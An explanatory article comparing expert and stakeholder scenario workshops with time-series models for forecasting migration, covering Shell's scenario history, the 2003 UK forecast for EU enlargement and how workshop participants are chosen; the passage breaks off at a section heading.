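# Scenario workshops with experts and stakeholders as a forecasting method, and what they add to time-series models

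## What a scenario workshop produces and what a time-series model produces

A scenario workshop is a facilitated meeting, often lasting two to three days, in which researchers, officials and people with a practical stake in a question write several accounts of how the future might unfold. A time-series model predicts a quantity statistically from its own past values. Governments and companies use both to plan for things like energy demand or international migration, and people loosely call both forecasting. The two give different kinds of answer, and much of the argument over whether workshops "work" comes from judging one kind by the standard of the other.

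### One question, two kinds of answer

Suppose a government wants to forecast annual immigration twenty years from now, and 150,000 people arrived last year. A statistician fits a time-series model to past annual counts. The model produces a central path, perhaps drifting down towards 100,000 a year, and a prediction interval around it, which is the range that should contain the future value with a stated probability, commonly 95 per cent.

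A workshop on the same question produces written scenarios. In June 2010 the International Migration Institute at Oxford brought 25 people together in The Hague to think about migration in Europe and North Africa up to 2030. Vezzoli, Bonfiglio and de Haas (2017) report in *Global migration futures* that the group drafted 16 scenarios, some of them about health care. Ageing countries will need more care workers, and some participants had noticed Japan's experiments with nurse robots. One future therefore has immigrants filling the shortage, and another has machines doing the work. Participants also considered a third possibility, in which care work becomes better paid and more respected. Immigration would differ a great deal between these futures, but the method does not involve estimating how likely each one is.

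El Mekaui (2026), in *Futures Studies and the Study of Migration*, describes a similar exercise from 2016 and 2017, in which four teams each wrote one future to 2030. In "My Country First!" states close their borders and mobility falls. In "World on Fire" states collapse and people move to survive. In "Opening Roads" governments welcome migration for its benefits, and in "Technopoly" automated planning lowers the demand for migrant labour. These four futures cannot be averaged, and a planner who gives each a one-in-four chance adds an assumption the teams never made.

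People add such assumptions anyway. The oil company Shell, which did more than any other firm to spread the method, commonly wrote three scenarios at a time by the mid-1970s and found that managers took the middle one as the best guess. From 1989 it normally wrote two, according to *Living in the Futures* (2013) by Wilkinson and Kupers, who both worked at Shell.

### Forecasts, projections, scenarios and surveys

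A forecast is a statement of what is likely to happen, ideally with its uncertainty, while a projection is a calculation of what follows if stated assumptions hold. The projection "If net immigration stays at 50,000 a year and birth rates do not change, the population will reach a certain size" can be correct even if nobody expects immigration to stay at 50,000. Readers often mistake projections for forecasts, and the people who publish projections do not always correct them.

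A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, usually one of a set and usually without a probability. Its narrative is the text describing the chain of events and causes that leads from today to the end state. Demographers use the term more loosely, also applying it to high and low variants of a projection. Pierre Wack, who led Shell's scenario work in the 1970s, objected to that kind of usage. Wack (1985) argued in *Scenarios* that a pair of scenarios with oil at 20 or 40 dollars a barrel only puts numbers on an uncertainty that everyone can already see, and that managers need an account of the forces that would produce either price.

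A workshop brings together experts and stakeholders. Experts have deep research or policy knowledge of the subject. Stakeholders are people whose work or lives the subject affects and who know it from practice, such as employers of seasonal workers or people who have migrated. One person can be both.

Delphi surveys also draw on experts, but they differ from both scenario workshops and time-series models. Respondents answer anonymously over several rounds, and between rounds they see the group's answers and may revise their own. Anonymity keeps a dominant personality from swaying the rest. The survey usually produces a set of estimates and a measure of how far the experts agree. Analysts may use those estimates in a scenario or feed them into a model, but a result such as "the median expert expects 120,000 immigrants" is a forecast by human judgement that doesn't describe how that outcome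 might come about.

Scenarios also differ in purpose. Vezzoli and colleagues borrow a division into predictive scenarios, which describe what is probable, exploratory ones, which describe what is possible, and normative ones, which describe what is preferable. For immigration, a predictive scenario would follow the course its writers think most likely. An exploratory one might trace what would happen if the main countries of origin grew old and rich and people stopped leaving them. A normative one would start from a future its writers want, perhaps one in which employers fill their vacancies through legal routes, and work backwards to the steps that lead there.

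Most workshops of the kind held in The Hague are exploratory, and their scenarios are judged by whether they are plausible. Vezzoli and colleagues define a plausible scenario as one that is possible and logically reasonable, and say its value does not depend on how likely it is. They also exclude apocalyptic and utopian futures as unrealistic. This is slightly inconsistent, because a group that rejects a scenario as unrealistic has made a rough judgement of probability, even without giving a figure.

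### How a time-series model works

The simplest time-series model is the random walk. Next year's value equals this year's value plus a random shock:

$$y_{t+1} = y_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

Here $y_t$ is immigration in year $t$, and $\varepsilon$ is the shock, which is zero on average, has standard deviation $\sigma$ and does not depend on earlier shocks. The best forecast for every future year is last year's figure, so if 150,000 people came last year, the central path stays flat at 150,000.

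The first-order autoregression adds a pull towards a long-run average:

$$y_{t+1} = c + \varphi\, y_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

The next value equals a constant $c$, plus $\varphi$ times the last value, plus a random shock. When $\varphi$ lies between 0 and 1, the series keeps returning to the average $c/(1-\varphi)$. If $c = 20{,}000$ and $\varphi = 0.8$, the average is 20,000 / 0.2 = 100,000. If the current value is 150,000, the forecast for next year is 20,000 + 0.8 × 150,000 = 140,000, and the forecast for the year after is 132,000. The gap to 100,000 shrinks by a fifth each year. If $\varphi$ equals 1 and $c$ equals 0, the formula becomes the random walk.

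The two models part company over uncertainty. In a random walk every shock is permanent. After $h$ years the series has absorbed $h$ shocks, and because the variances of independent shocks add up, the total variance is $h\sigma^2$ and the standard deviation is $\sigma\sqrt{h}$. The band therefore grows with the square root of the horizon: four times as many years make it twice as wide. In the autoregression a shock fades. After $k$ years only $\varphi^k$ of it remains, so the variance after $h$ years is

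$$\sigma^2\left(1+\varphi^2+\varphi^4+\dots+\varphi^{2(h-1)}\right)=\sigma^2\,\frac{1-\varphi^{2h}}{1-\varphi^2}$$

As $h$ grows, this sum climbs towards a ceiling of $\sigma^2/(1-\varphi^2)$ and stops. With shocks of a typical size of 10,000 people, normally distributed, the two models give these 95 per cent intervals:

| Years ahead | Random walk: centre | Random walk: interval | Autoregression: centre | Autoregression: interval |
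|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150,000 | 130,400 to 169,600 | 140,000 | 120,400 to 159,600 |
| 5 | 150,000 | 106,200 to 193,800 | 116,400 | 85,500 to 147,200 |
| 10 | 150,000 | 88,000 to 212,000 | 105,400 | 72,900 to 137,800 |
| 20 | 150,000 | 62,300 to 237,700 | 100,600 | 67,900 to 133,200 |

The autoregression's band barely widens between year ten and year twenty, while the random walk's grows by more than 40 per cent. Statisticians call this autoregression stationary because it returns to a stable average and spread, and the random walk non-stationary because it does not.

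Both models start from the same last figure and use shocks of the same size, but because their values of $\varphi$ differ, a figure of 200,000 immigrants twenty years ahead is plausible under one and very unlikely under the other. With only twenty or thirty annual counts, a statistical test often cannot distinguish a $\varphi$ of 0.9 from a $\varphi$ of 1, so the analyst has to base much of the twenty-year forecast on other grounds. This is one place where expert opinion can enter a model, as a prior distribution (what one believes about $\varphi$ before using the data). The intervals above assume that $c$, $\varphi$ and $\sigma$ are known exactly, so an analyst who estimates them from a short record should report wider intervals.

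A prediction interval calculated from a time-series model's formula does not cover the chance that the formula itself stops holding. Italy sent out more migrants than it took in until about 1980, then became a country of net immigration. Vezzoli and colleagues point out that anyone extrapolating from the 1960s and 1970s would have forecast continued high emigration. They also cite a 2003 study for the British Home Office that forecast net immigration of about 5,000 to 13,000 a year after the European Union's 2004 enlargement. Net immigration from eight of the ten new member states alone averaged 42,000 a year between the end of 2004 and the end of 2010. The forecasters had no record of free movement from those countries to Britain, so they used data on migration from elsewhere.

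### Kahn, Berger and the origins of scenario planning

The idea that some uncertainty cannot be calculated goes back to the beginnings of scenario planning. Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, traces the method to a text from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the American military. In it, Herman Kahn, who was a RAND analyst in the 1950s, and his colleague Irwin Mann separated two kinds of uncertainty. "Statistical uncertainty" came from random fluctuation, like the shocks in the formulas above, and analysts could compute it. "Real uncertainty" came from differences in people's assumptions and aims, and no probability calculation could deal with it.

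Kahn used scenarios for the second kind. He left RAND in 1961 to found the Hudson Institute, where he described a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that should show how a situation might come about, step by step, and what each actor could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along. His first scenarios were about nuclear war. By the end of the 1960s, the institute was selling the approach to corporations whose planners had lost faith in their own forecasts.

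In France, the philosopher Gaston Berger developed a different practice, called La Prospective, at about the same time. Its users build normative scenarios by first identifying a desirable future and then using quantitative methods to examine how the important variables would have to develop to reach it.

According to Wilkinson and Kupers, the American approach came to attach probabilities to outcomes and the French one concentrated on what should happen, while Shell's planners avoided both and asked only that a scenario be plausible. This slightly oversimplifies Kahn's approach, since Fosbrook's evidence suggests he turned to stories exactly where probabilities could no longer be estimated. Scenarios and the Delphi survey both came out of RAND, though they use expert judgement quite differently, and this shared origin may be one reason people still confuse them.

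Shell turned to scenarios after being disappointed by a computerised planning system, introduced in 1965, that looked six years ahead and largely assumed that current trends would continue. In 1967 Wack and another planner, Ted Newland, took part in an exercise at the Hudson Institute on the world up to the year 2000. Wack then tried the method at Shell's French subsidiary by crossing two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the future of French oil regulation. This produced an early scenario matrix, a two-by-two grid, but it disappointed him because the four futures suggested only obvious and conflicting strategies.

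Wack concluded from the failure that planners should find the parts of the future that are already settled and separate them from the real uncertainties before writing scenarios. Wack called these settled parts predetermined elements and gave monsoon rain as an example. If very heavy rain falls on the upper Ganges, there is little doubt that the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later and Benares two days after that.

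### What Shell foresaw of the 1973 oil crisis

In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut output and imposed an embargo, and the price of oil quadrupled. The documents support part of the usual story that Shell had foreseen this. Vezzoli and colleagues repeat the story and add that the warning let the company adapt its production at once, and Shell (2013) dates its reputation for scenario work to its 1973 scenarios. Fosbrook calls the story an urban legend.

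Shell's planners correctly foresaw, in writing, that oil prices would rise. They reasoned country by country. Saudi Arabia had enormous reserves but could not usefully spend the income from pumping them as fast as the West wished. Other producers could spend any amount but had less oil. No country had both ample reserves and an ample need for money, so none had a reason to meet the demand that the oil companies were forecasting. The planners concluded that producers would hold back and prices would rise. Wack's team presented this to top management in September 1972 as one family of three scenarios. A second family of three assumed that supply would be sufficient. The planners wrote it mainly to show how much would have to go right, and one of its scenarios required three highly unlikely developments at once.

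The planners tied the disruption to 1975, when a price agreement with the producers was due for renegotiation, but it came two years earlier. In the 1973 scenarios, they treated the disruption as certain and left open when it would come and how high prices would go.

Shell's scenarios put the price of oil far too low. Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, gives the figures from Shell's internal papers. In January 1971 its planners could not imagine oil above 2.75 dollars a barrel by 1975. Two years later their highest-priced scenario, "Energy Crisis", had oil at 6.15 dollars. Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, recalls privately telling the company's chairman to expect 10 to 12 dollars, and says the actual rise was in line with this. He is recalling his own forecast about fifty years later, but if his account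 is accurate, one informed forecast predicted the price better than the whole set of scenarios.

Shell was not the only oil company to anticipate shortages. Andersson (2021), in *Ghost in a Shell*, a history based on the scenario archives at Oxford, mentions a BP study that as early as 1967 predicted a supply squeeze by the producers' cartel OPEC. Turnbull (2022), in *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'*, notes that other oil companies also warned governments of shortages.

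It is harder to tell whether the scenarios changed what Shell did. Wack estimated that no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 set, and the planners redesigned their work as a result. Fosbrook doubts that anyone can show the scenarios led to better strategy or higher profits, and thinks that business journalists created much of the legend about them afterwards. Turnbull accepts much of this, but concludes from Wack's papers that the work did influence the company, and from British government files that it shaped how ministers thought about saving energy. Jefferson connects at least one large decision directly with the early scenarios. They had suggested that higher oil prices would favour coal and nuclear power, and in 1973 Shell bought half of a company developing a new type of nuclear reactor. It sold its share in 1981 after concluding that nobody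 could build the reactor at a profit.

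## When to use a model, a workshop or both

The choice between a time-series model and a scenario workshop depends on how far ahead the forecast is for, how long and reliable the past record is, and whether the forces behind that record are likely to stay the same. A model does best with a short horizon, a long record and steady forces, and most real questions offer only some of these. In 2003, when the British government wanted a forecast of immigration from eastern Europe, the horizon was fairly short, but there was no useful record and the rules were about to change.

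### How far ahead a forecast is useful

Kees van der Heijden, a former Shell planner who wrote widely on scenarios, split the future into three stretches. In the near future, most of what matters is already in place, so a forecast is the right tool. Further out, some forces are settled and others are not, so planners should write scenarios that share the settled ones and differ in the rest. Beyond that, so little is settled that neither method is much help.

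*White Paper on Migration Uncertainty* (Bijak, Vono de Vilhena and Potančoková, 2023) gives similar advice, based on the EU-funded QuantMig project. It recommends early-warning models for the short term, forecasts for the medium term, meaning only a few years ahead, and scenarios for long-term strategy. It sets no outer limit on scenarios, and the project's own run to 2060. The ageing of Europe's population already determines part of what the continent will look like in 2060, so Van der Heijden's argument does not necessarily count against looking that far ahead. The project found that even a surge of immigration followed by persistent flows would only slightly change the size and age structure of Europe's labour force by then.

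How many years count as "near" depends on the series and on how much error the planner can tolerate. With typical shocks of 10,000 people a year, a random walk's 95 per cent interval reaches about 39,200 either side of the central path after four years, so a housing ministry that can tolerate an error of 40,000 can use the model for about that long. If it can tolerate 80,000, it can use the model for nearly 17 years. The interval of an autoregression with a $\varphi$ of 0.8 levels off at about 32,700 either side, so the ministry could use it at any horizon if the series returns to a stable average. That assumption becomes harder to justify the further ahead the ministry looks.

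The choice of method depends on the data as well as the forecast horizon. Bijak, Disney and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing time series models for forecasting international migration*, treated about 20 annual figures as the minimum for fitting the full set of standard models. Poor data can be as much of a problem as a short series. Britain's main source was the International Passenger Survey, whose interviewers asked travellers how long they intended to stay. In 2016 they identified only just over 3,000 migrants, so the standard error was above 3 per cent for total immigration and much higher for single nationalities. An ordinary time-series model cannot separate this sampling noise from real changes in migration, so it treats both as shocks.

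### Uncertainty about causes and uncertainty about conditions

Vezzoli and colleagues distinguish model uncertainty, which is about how a cause works, from contextual uncertainty, which is about what that cause will do next. Suppose immigration falls when unemployment rises. Model uncertainty is not knowing whether an extra percentage point of unemployment cuts immigration by 2 per cent or by 10. Contextual uncertainty is not knowing whether unemployment will be 4 per cent or 9 per cent in ten years.

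The context can include things that seem to have little to do with migration, such as the price of oil, an example given by Vezzoli and colleagues. The 1973 oil crisis led European countries to cut back recruitment of foreign workers and turned the Gulf states into major destinations. An analyst in 1970 who understood labour migration perfectly would still have needed to foresee the crisis. Technology involves both kinds of uncertainty. Cheaper travel and better communications may encourage people to move, or may let them commute and work remotely instead, and nobody knows how fast the next improvements will spread.

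Better data and research can reduce model uncertainty, but they reduce contextual uncertainty much less because nobody can collect data on the future. A workshop is better suited to contextual uncertainty because participants can vary the conditions and work out what each set would lead to. But they still rely on their own beliefs about causes, so if they all overrate the effect of border controls, every scenario they write will contain that mistake.

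Bijak, Disney and colleagues came close to separating the two kinds of uncertainty. They built a model that forecast British migration from its own past values and from unemployment, then gave it the unemployment rates that actually occurred in the forecast period. This removed the contextual uncertainty about unemployment. The forecast errors were reasonable, but the intervals were far too wide. The team also modelled labour migration alone, where unemployment ought to matter most. This model explained past labour migration well but missed the downturn after the 2008 financial crisis.

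### The forecast made before the 2004 enlargement

Eight formerly communist countries, along with Cyprus and Malta, were due to join the EU in May 2004. The Home Office asked a team led by Christian Dustmann, an economist at University College London, how many of their citizens would move to Britain. In June 2003 the team forecast a net gain of 5,000 to 13,000 people a year up to 2010. That November the minister Beverley Hughes cited the work in a parliamentary answer and said the numbers would not be significant (Hansard, 2003).

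Because the Iron Curtain had left no usable migration record, the team used passenger survey figures for the rest of the world from 1975 to 2000, grouped into nine regions. Mervyn Stone, a statistician at the same university, reconstructed their method in *Prediction of future migration flows to the UK and Germany*. By his account, they assumed that each region's net migration to Britain, as a share of the region's population, fluctuated around a fixed level. They also tried adding the income gap between Britain and each region. The result implied that a wider gap meant fewer migrants, which made no economic sense, so they dropped income from the British forecast.

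This left a very simple calculation. Across the nine regions, Britain gained an average of about 64 migrants a year for every million people living there. The new member states had about 76 million people. For the high estimate, the team added one standard deviation of the regional levels, about 100 per million:

$$64 \times 76 \approx 4{,}900 \qquad\qquad 164 \times 76 \approx 12{,}500$$

These round up to the 5,000 and the 13,000. The average was low partly because the data included India, Pakistan and the United States, whose populations are so large that even a large number of migrants is a tiny share. This explanation comes from the paper itself.

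The recorded average of 42,000 a year was more than three times the high estimate and about eight times the low one. The true figure was probably higher. According to the Migration Observatory's *Net migration exceeded 200,000 every year from 2004-2011, ONS concludes*, the passenger survey was slow to cover the smaller airports that many eastern Europeans used. Britain's statistical office later found that it had undercounted total net migration by more than 60,000 in each of 2005, 2006 and 2008.

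Dustmann's main defence was that other governments had not done what they had announced. He told the House of Lords that his team had assumed Germany, Italy and other large economies would open their labour markets too (Select Committee on Economic Affairs, *Minutes of Evidence*, 2007). Only Britain, Ireland and Sweden gave the new citizens an unrestricted right to work in May 2004, according to the committee's *First Report*. Dustmann was "absolutely sure" that fewer people would have come to Britain if Germany had opened its labour market. In 2003 his team had warned, in a summary quoted by Stone, that some migrants might choose Britain if Germany kept restrictions for longer. They added that even in the worst case the numbers were "not likely to be overly large".

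The team forecast that Germany would gain between 20,000 and 210,000 people a year, but thought the top figure was very likely too high. If it had been right, and one in seven of those migrants had chosen Britain instead of Germany, Britain would have gained another 30,000 a year, enough to close the gap between 13,000 and 42,000. If the bottom figure had been right, the gap would have remained even if all of them had chosen Britain. In *From EU expansion to Brexit*, Portes (2025) concludes that some diversion clearly occurred, especially from Germany, but that its size is hard to determine.

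Dustmann also stressed that the forecast was a ten-year average of arrivals minus departures. He told the Select Committee on Economic Affairs that it would probably look much better by 2014, because many early arrivals would go home. Later figures do not support this. Net migration from the eight countries was 423,000 between 2004 and 2012, or 47,000 a year, according to *Immigrant population*, published by the bpb, Germany's federal agency for civic education.

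The closed labour markets probably explain a substantial part of the miss, but the method was also at fault. A net inflow of 42,000 required about 550 migrants per million people, almost five standard deviations above the team's average and practically impossible under their model. That confidence was unjustified because none of their data came from the countries in question, and their high estimate allowed for only one standard deviation. Bijak, Disney and colleagues attribute the British miss to assuming stationary errors and omitting free movement. They note that the team's forecast for Germany, which kept its restrictions, was relatively accurate, although its range of 20,000 to 210,000 was so wide that the outcome was likely to fall within it.

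The team could have published a second forecast for the case in which Britain opened its labour market and Germany did not. That would have been a simple scenario, and thinking of it did not require a three-day workshop. A workshop that included German officials or Polish recruitment agents might have made that case harder to dismiss in one sentence. The campaign group Migration Watch UK (2003) wrote that July that all such estimates were guesswork, but that 40,000 a year was more plausible. Its figure was very close to the recorded one, though one good guess is weak evidence that judgement beats a model. A better forecast might not have changed the policy. Portes says the forecast was not a major factor in the decision, and that ministers cared more about relations with the new members, the needs of the economy and the difficulty of enforcing restrictions.

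### How the standard models did on British migration

Bijak, Disney and colleagues tested how well standard models would have forecast British migration if analysts had used them just before a shock. They used data up to 2003, the last year before the EU enlargement, to forecast the ten years to 2013, and data up to 2008, at the start of the financial crisis, to forecast the next five. They forecast four series of arrivals, four of departures and one of asylum seekers.

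They assessed 198 models, most of them versions of five basic types. These included the autoregression, the same model applied to yearly changes, a random walk with drift (which adds a constant yearly rise or fall), and a model in which the series returns to a sloping line instead of a fixed average. The team fitted each type once from the data alone and once with expert judgement added as prior distributions. They also tried models that used unemployment, and models built from the errors in official projections since 1970. Those errors had grown almost linearly with the forecast horizon.

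They measured the size of the errors in several ways, but based their final ratings only on bias and coverage. They measured bias by the mean percentage error, which is a rough guide because even large errors in opposite directions can cancel out. A forecast that is 10 per cent too high one year and 10 per cent too low the next has a mean percentage error of zero. Coverage is the share of actual outcomes that fell inside the model's 50 and 80 per cent intervals. If an 80 per cent interval is accurate, about eight outcomes in ten should fall inside it, but this is also a rough check because five or ten consecutive years are a small sample.

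The models did well only where migration was stable. For long, stationary series, the autoregression and a similar model had small errors and accurate intervals. The best example was immigration of British citizens, which the autoregression forecast at a steady 95,000 or so a year. For asylum seekers and immigration from the EU, the random walk could represent the uncertainty more realistically, but its central forecast could still be very inaccurate. No model forecast well from a short series or across a shock such as EU enlargement, and the team declined to name a best model.

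Simple outside knowledge improved some of the forecasts. The team took the models fitted to immigration from the EU up to 2003 and scaled up their constant term in proportion to the growth in the EU's population when the new members joined. This cut the bias considerably in the autoregression and its close relative, but made little difference to the other three types of model. The autoregressions with expert input also gave a 50 per cent chance that yearly immigration, counting arrivals only, would average between 100,000 and 200,000 from 2004 to 2013. The actual average was probably just above 150,000. This is encouraging, but the researchers chose the adjustment about a decade after the enlargement, when they knew that immigration had jumped, which forecasters in 2003 could not have known.

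The team left scenarios out of the comparison because scenarios have no stated probabilities to check against the frequency of errors. The results therefore show which models work on which kinds of migration, but not whether a workshop would have done better.

### Whether models only extrapolate

Some models can do more than continue the past, although advocates of scenarios often say that none can. Vezzoli and colleagues argue that conventional forecasts extend recent trends in a straight line, assume that power relations, economies and policies will stay stable, and so predict "more of the same". This is a fair criticism of the 2003 forecast for Britain, which multiplied a historical average by a population.

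A random walk without drift does not project a trend. Starting from 150,000 immigrants, its twenty-year interval runs from about 62,000 to 238,000, which covers both a fall and a rise of more than half. The United Nations has published migration forecasts with probabilities for every country since July 2024, as the statistician Adrian Raftery notes in his foreword to *From Uncertainty to Policy* (2024), edited by Bijak. Analysts can also model rare surges directly. If a country had two in the past forty years, the chance of at least one is about 5 per cent in any given year and about 40 per cent over the next ten years.

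Models with explanatory variables can also represent changed conditions. An analyst can enter an unemployment rate of 10 per cent, even if the current rate is 4, and see how the forecast changes. Fertig and Kahanec (2015) did something similar with policy scenarios in *Projections of potential flows to the enlarging EU*, using data on migration after the 2004 enlargement to forecast flows from Ukraine, Croatia and other eastern neighbours. Michael Fertig had also worked on the 2003 Home Office forecast, when analysts lacked this kind of data.

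A model with explanatory variables assumes that past relationships will hold, and a random walk assumes that future shocks will be similar in size to past ones. Scenario advocates are right that neither can include a cause its builder has not thought of. Analysts sometimes mark a past shock as a one-off event so that it does not distort the rest of the model. Bijak, Disney and colleagues warn that this can make the forecast look more certain than it should, because another shock may occur. Even a good record of a similar event may not be enough for an accurate forecast. Britain had ten years' experience of free movement from eastern Europe when it lifted its restrictions on Bulgarian and Romanian workers in 2014, but Portes reports that the resulting flows were again much larger than expected.

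A wide interval also doesn't show what could cause high or low values. If immigration could be anywhere from 62,000 to 238,000, a housing ministry learns that it should be flexible, but not which events would push the figure up or what early signs to look for. Scenarios can describe those events, which is useful even if the ministry trusts the interval.

### Matching the method to the question

The OECD's *How should the forecasting model be developed*, part of a toolkit on migration forecasting, uses stationarity as the main test of a data series. A few kinds of migration, such as family migration, are stable enough to forecast from past data alone. The OECD notes that forecasters increasingly use Bayesian or machine-learning models for other kinds.

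The OECD also warns about explanatory variables such as unemployment, which have to be forecast before they can be used to forecast migration, so the errors build up. If immigration is 500,000 a year and each extra point of unemployment cuts it by 5 per cent, an unemployment forecast that is two points out shifts the migration forecast by about 50,000, even if the 5 per cent figure is right. The OECD calls unemployment a powerful explanatory factor for all categories of migration and cites Bijak, Disney and colleagues, but they were more cautious. They found a link with total migration and with migration from the older EU members, and they advised analysts to apply such models to specific flows and short horizons.

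The table applies this advice to four questions that a government might ask.

| Question | Record and forces | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| How many British citizens will return over the next five years? | Long record, steady forces | Autoregression |
| Will asylum applications surge in the next few months? | Volatile record, sudden conflicts | Early-warning model |
| How many people will come from a country that is about to gain free movement? | Little relevant record, changing rules | Model run under several policy assumptions, with expert judgement on each |
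| How might migration between North Africa and Europe look in twenty years? | Causes themselves may change | Workshop, with population projections as evidence |

The third question needs both approaches. Experts and stakeholders can identify the policy choices that matter, including those of other governments, and a model can estimate the flow under each. The experts may also have to judge how far evidence from another country applies. Britain's budget watchdog, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), already combines a model with judgement in its official forecasts. According to the OBR's *Forecasting net migration*, its analysts use a model that incorporates new data, policy changes and assumptions about how many immigrants stay, but the published forecast is the collective judgement of a committee. This is a single forecast by a small group of specialists, whereas a workshop would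 include outsiders and ask them to describe several possible futures.

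## Choosing the participants and preparing the evidence

Because participants supply most of the content of the scenarios, organisers shape the result before anyone meets by deciding what to ask, whom to invite and which data to show. Oxford's Global Migration Futures project began in July 2009 and spent almost a year preparing for its first workshop, in The Hague, which produced 16 draft scenarios.

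### Fixing the question, the region and the horizon

A company writes scenarios about its own business, but migration has no such obvious boundary, so Vezzoli and colleagues had to choose one. They considered pairs of countries with heavy migration between them, but studying movement from Turkey to Germany, for example, would mean assuming that the route will still matter in twenty years. They also rejected categories such as labour migrants or refugees, which governments define for their own purposes. They settled on regions, because a region can contain both countries that people leave and countries that people move to. Regional scenarios are less precise, however, and Portugal's housing ministry could not use one for Southern Europe to work out how many homes to build.

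The team chose 2030 as its horizon. Twenty years is long enough for population ageing and other slow changes to matter, and the researchers thought it was short enough to keep the scenarios from becoming too speculative.

The Oxford team also postponed discussion of migration policy, the subject that dominates public debate, until participants had examined the wider forces. Company planners separate forces that a firm cannot influence, such as ageing, from those it can, such as its dealings with suppliers. The team put migration policy in the second group because migration and policy affect each other. This order makes sense for a twenty-year horizon, although the 2004 enlargement showed how much a few governments' decisions can matter within a year or two.

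Some organisers fix more of the framework in advance. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) scheduled a scenario workshop in Vienna for 21 and 22 May 2025 (*Foresight workshop on scenarios for fundamental rights in Europe in 2040*, 2025). According to FRA's *Exploring futures of fundamental rights in the European Union*, the agency first used the European Commission's existing scenarios to explore the trends it had collected. The framework had two axes: whether the EU's standing was strong or weak, and whether global relations were collaborative or hostile. EU officials can easily combine the results with their other work, but the participants inherited much of the Commission's view of which uncertainties matter.

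### What the Oxford interviews were for

The Oxford researchers interviewed 33 people with different kinds of expertise in migration. They asked what drives migration now, what might drive it later, what was most uncertain, and which futures the interviewees would welcome or fear. The team summarised the recurring themes in a confidential report for the interviewees and the workshop participants.

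The interviews also helped to assess whether candidates could think well about an uncertain future, which is much harder to find out than what they specialise in. Vezzoli and colleagues wanted people "with the capacity to doubt", who would listen, ask questions and suspend their own judgement. They warn that questioning one's own assumptions for days can be frustrating and uncomfortable. They suggest an online survey where interviews would take too long or cost too much. They also relied heavily on partner institutions to find suitable people in each region.

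Open-minded participants will probably have a better discussion, but they may underestimate how stubborn a minister or an electorate can be. Many people with influence over migration policy hold firm views, some of them for decades.

Participants in the Oxford project included political scientists, geographers, officials, trade unionists and journalists, as well as people from Shell and Dahabshiil, a money-transfer company. The project defined stakeholders as people with a stake in migration "by virtue of their work", such as employers, union leaders, charity staff and government officials. This definition does not clearly include migrants whose stake comes from their own lives rather than their work, though some participants may have been migrants.

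### How many people, and from where

PACES, an EU-funded project on how people and governments make decisions about migration, used the Oxford method again in November 2025. *Migration between Europe and Africa in 2045* (Bonfiglio and Vezzoli, 2026) reports that 16 people from four sectors took part, although an annex gives the number as 12. Six were project partners, and two were migrants who had taken part in the project's earlier research.

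| | Global Migration Futures, 2010 | PACES, 2025 | FRA, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 25 | 16 | 35 |
| Background | Research, government, business, unions, international and civil society organisations, media | Research, government, business, international and civil society organisations | EU institutions, national human rights bodies, research, civil society |
| People directly affected | No separate category | Two migrants | No separate category |
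| Horizon | 2030 | 2045 | 2040 |

These are ordinary sizes. Andersen, Hansen and Selin (2021), in *Stakeholder inclusion in scenario planning*, reviewed 30 European projects and found that most workshops had between 10 and 30 participants. Fewer people work together on each set of scenarios. PACES split its participants into two groups of about eight. The workshop in The Hague covered three regions and also had a group on China, which leaves about six people for each. In a group that small, one employer may be the only source of the employers' view.

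The mix of people in each group affected the PACES scenarios. One group took a European perspective and had more European members, while the other took an African perspective and had more African members. The European group centred its scenarios on war, which Bonfiglio and Vezzoli link to the fighting in Ukraine and Palestine at the time. The African group focused on autocratic government and the effect of AI on jobs. The groups also had different assignments, so their membership explains only part of the difference.

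### What stakeholders know that specialists may not

Stakeholders see parts of migration that are rarely recorded in researchers' datasets. Vezzoli and colleagues compare a health worker, who knows migrants as colleagues and patients, with a business executive, who thinks about the supply, skills and cost of labour and cares less about nationality. The two would notice different early signs of change.

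Participants' knowledge can change what a scenario exercise studies. In *Anticipating return migration to Ukraine*, Udovyk and M-Domènech (2024) describe a project with 20 displaced Ukrainians in Spain that was meant to study whether people would go back. At the first workshop, in Valencia in May 2023, the participants widened the question to the future of displaced Ukrainians wherever they ended up living. In August they chose two uncertainties for their scenario matrix: whether people would return, and how much energy they would have to help rebuild the country. Two participants in their forties from Kharkiv differed completely on the second. One had lost a home and friends and barely had the strength to cope with life, while the other wanted to go back because rebuilding gave life meaning. If both returned, migration statistics would not record this difference.

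The participants also cast doubt on existing data. A 2023 report cited by Udovyk and M-Domènech found that 63 per cent of Ukrainians abroad intended to return, but one participant admitted to answering "yes" in such surveys while being unsure. An analyst who put the 63 per cent straight into a forecast could therefore be counting unsure people as intending to return.

Udovyk and M-Domènech argue that experts may overlook factors like returnees' energy. They also acknowledge an earlier study of Ukrainian labour migrants that divided returnees into those disappointed with life abroad and those who had achieved what they left to do. This is quite close to the difference between an exhausted and an energetic return. The researcher drew the distinction from interviews with migrants, so workshops are not the only way to get this knowledge.

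### From being consulted to owning the process

Inviting affected people does not determine how much power they have. In *Scenarios in Computing Research*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) reviewed 59 papers in which computer scientists used scenarios to think about new technologies, and sorted them by level of participation on a four-level scale from earlier research on AI design. Three papers involved no participation.

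| Degree | What participants can do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | Rank, choose between or comment on options that the researchers wrote | 21 |
| Include | Change the researchers' options, without helping to create them | 13 |
| Collaborate | Help to create the scenarios, but with less authority than the researchers | 17 |
| Own | Design the process together with the researchers and have authority over the outcome | 5 |

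An interior ministry would be consulting asylum seekers if it asked them to rank four finished scenarios. It would be including them if it let them rewrite parts, and collaborating with them if it invited them to draft new scenarios alongside officials. They would own the process only if they could also shape the question and decide what the ministry published.

By this standard, the workshop in The Hague was a collaboration. Its participants drafted the scenarios, but the research team revised eight of the 16 using the scientific literature. The Valencia project came closer to ownership because participants changed the question, chose the uncertainties and named the scenarios, although the researchers still structured the sessions and drew the policy conclusions.

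Giving participants more control does not always produce better scenarios. In the most hopeful Valencia scenario, participants imagined a Ukraine with both "skyrocketing economic growth" and a "slow life", a combination an economist in the room might have questioned. But if the researchers had only asked participants to rank finished scenarios, the topic of energy would probably never have come up.

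### How selection goes wrong

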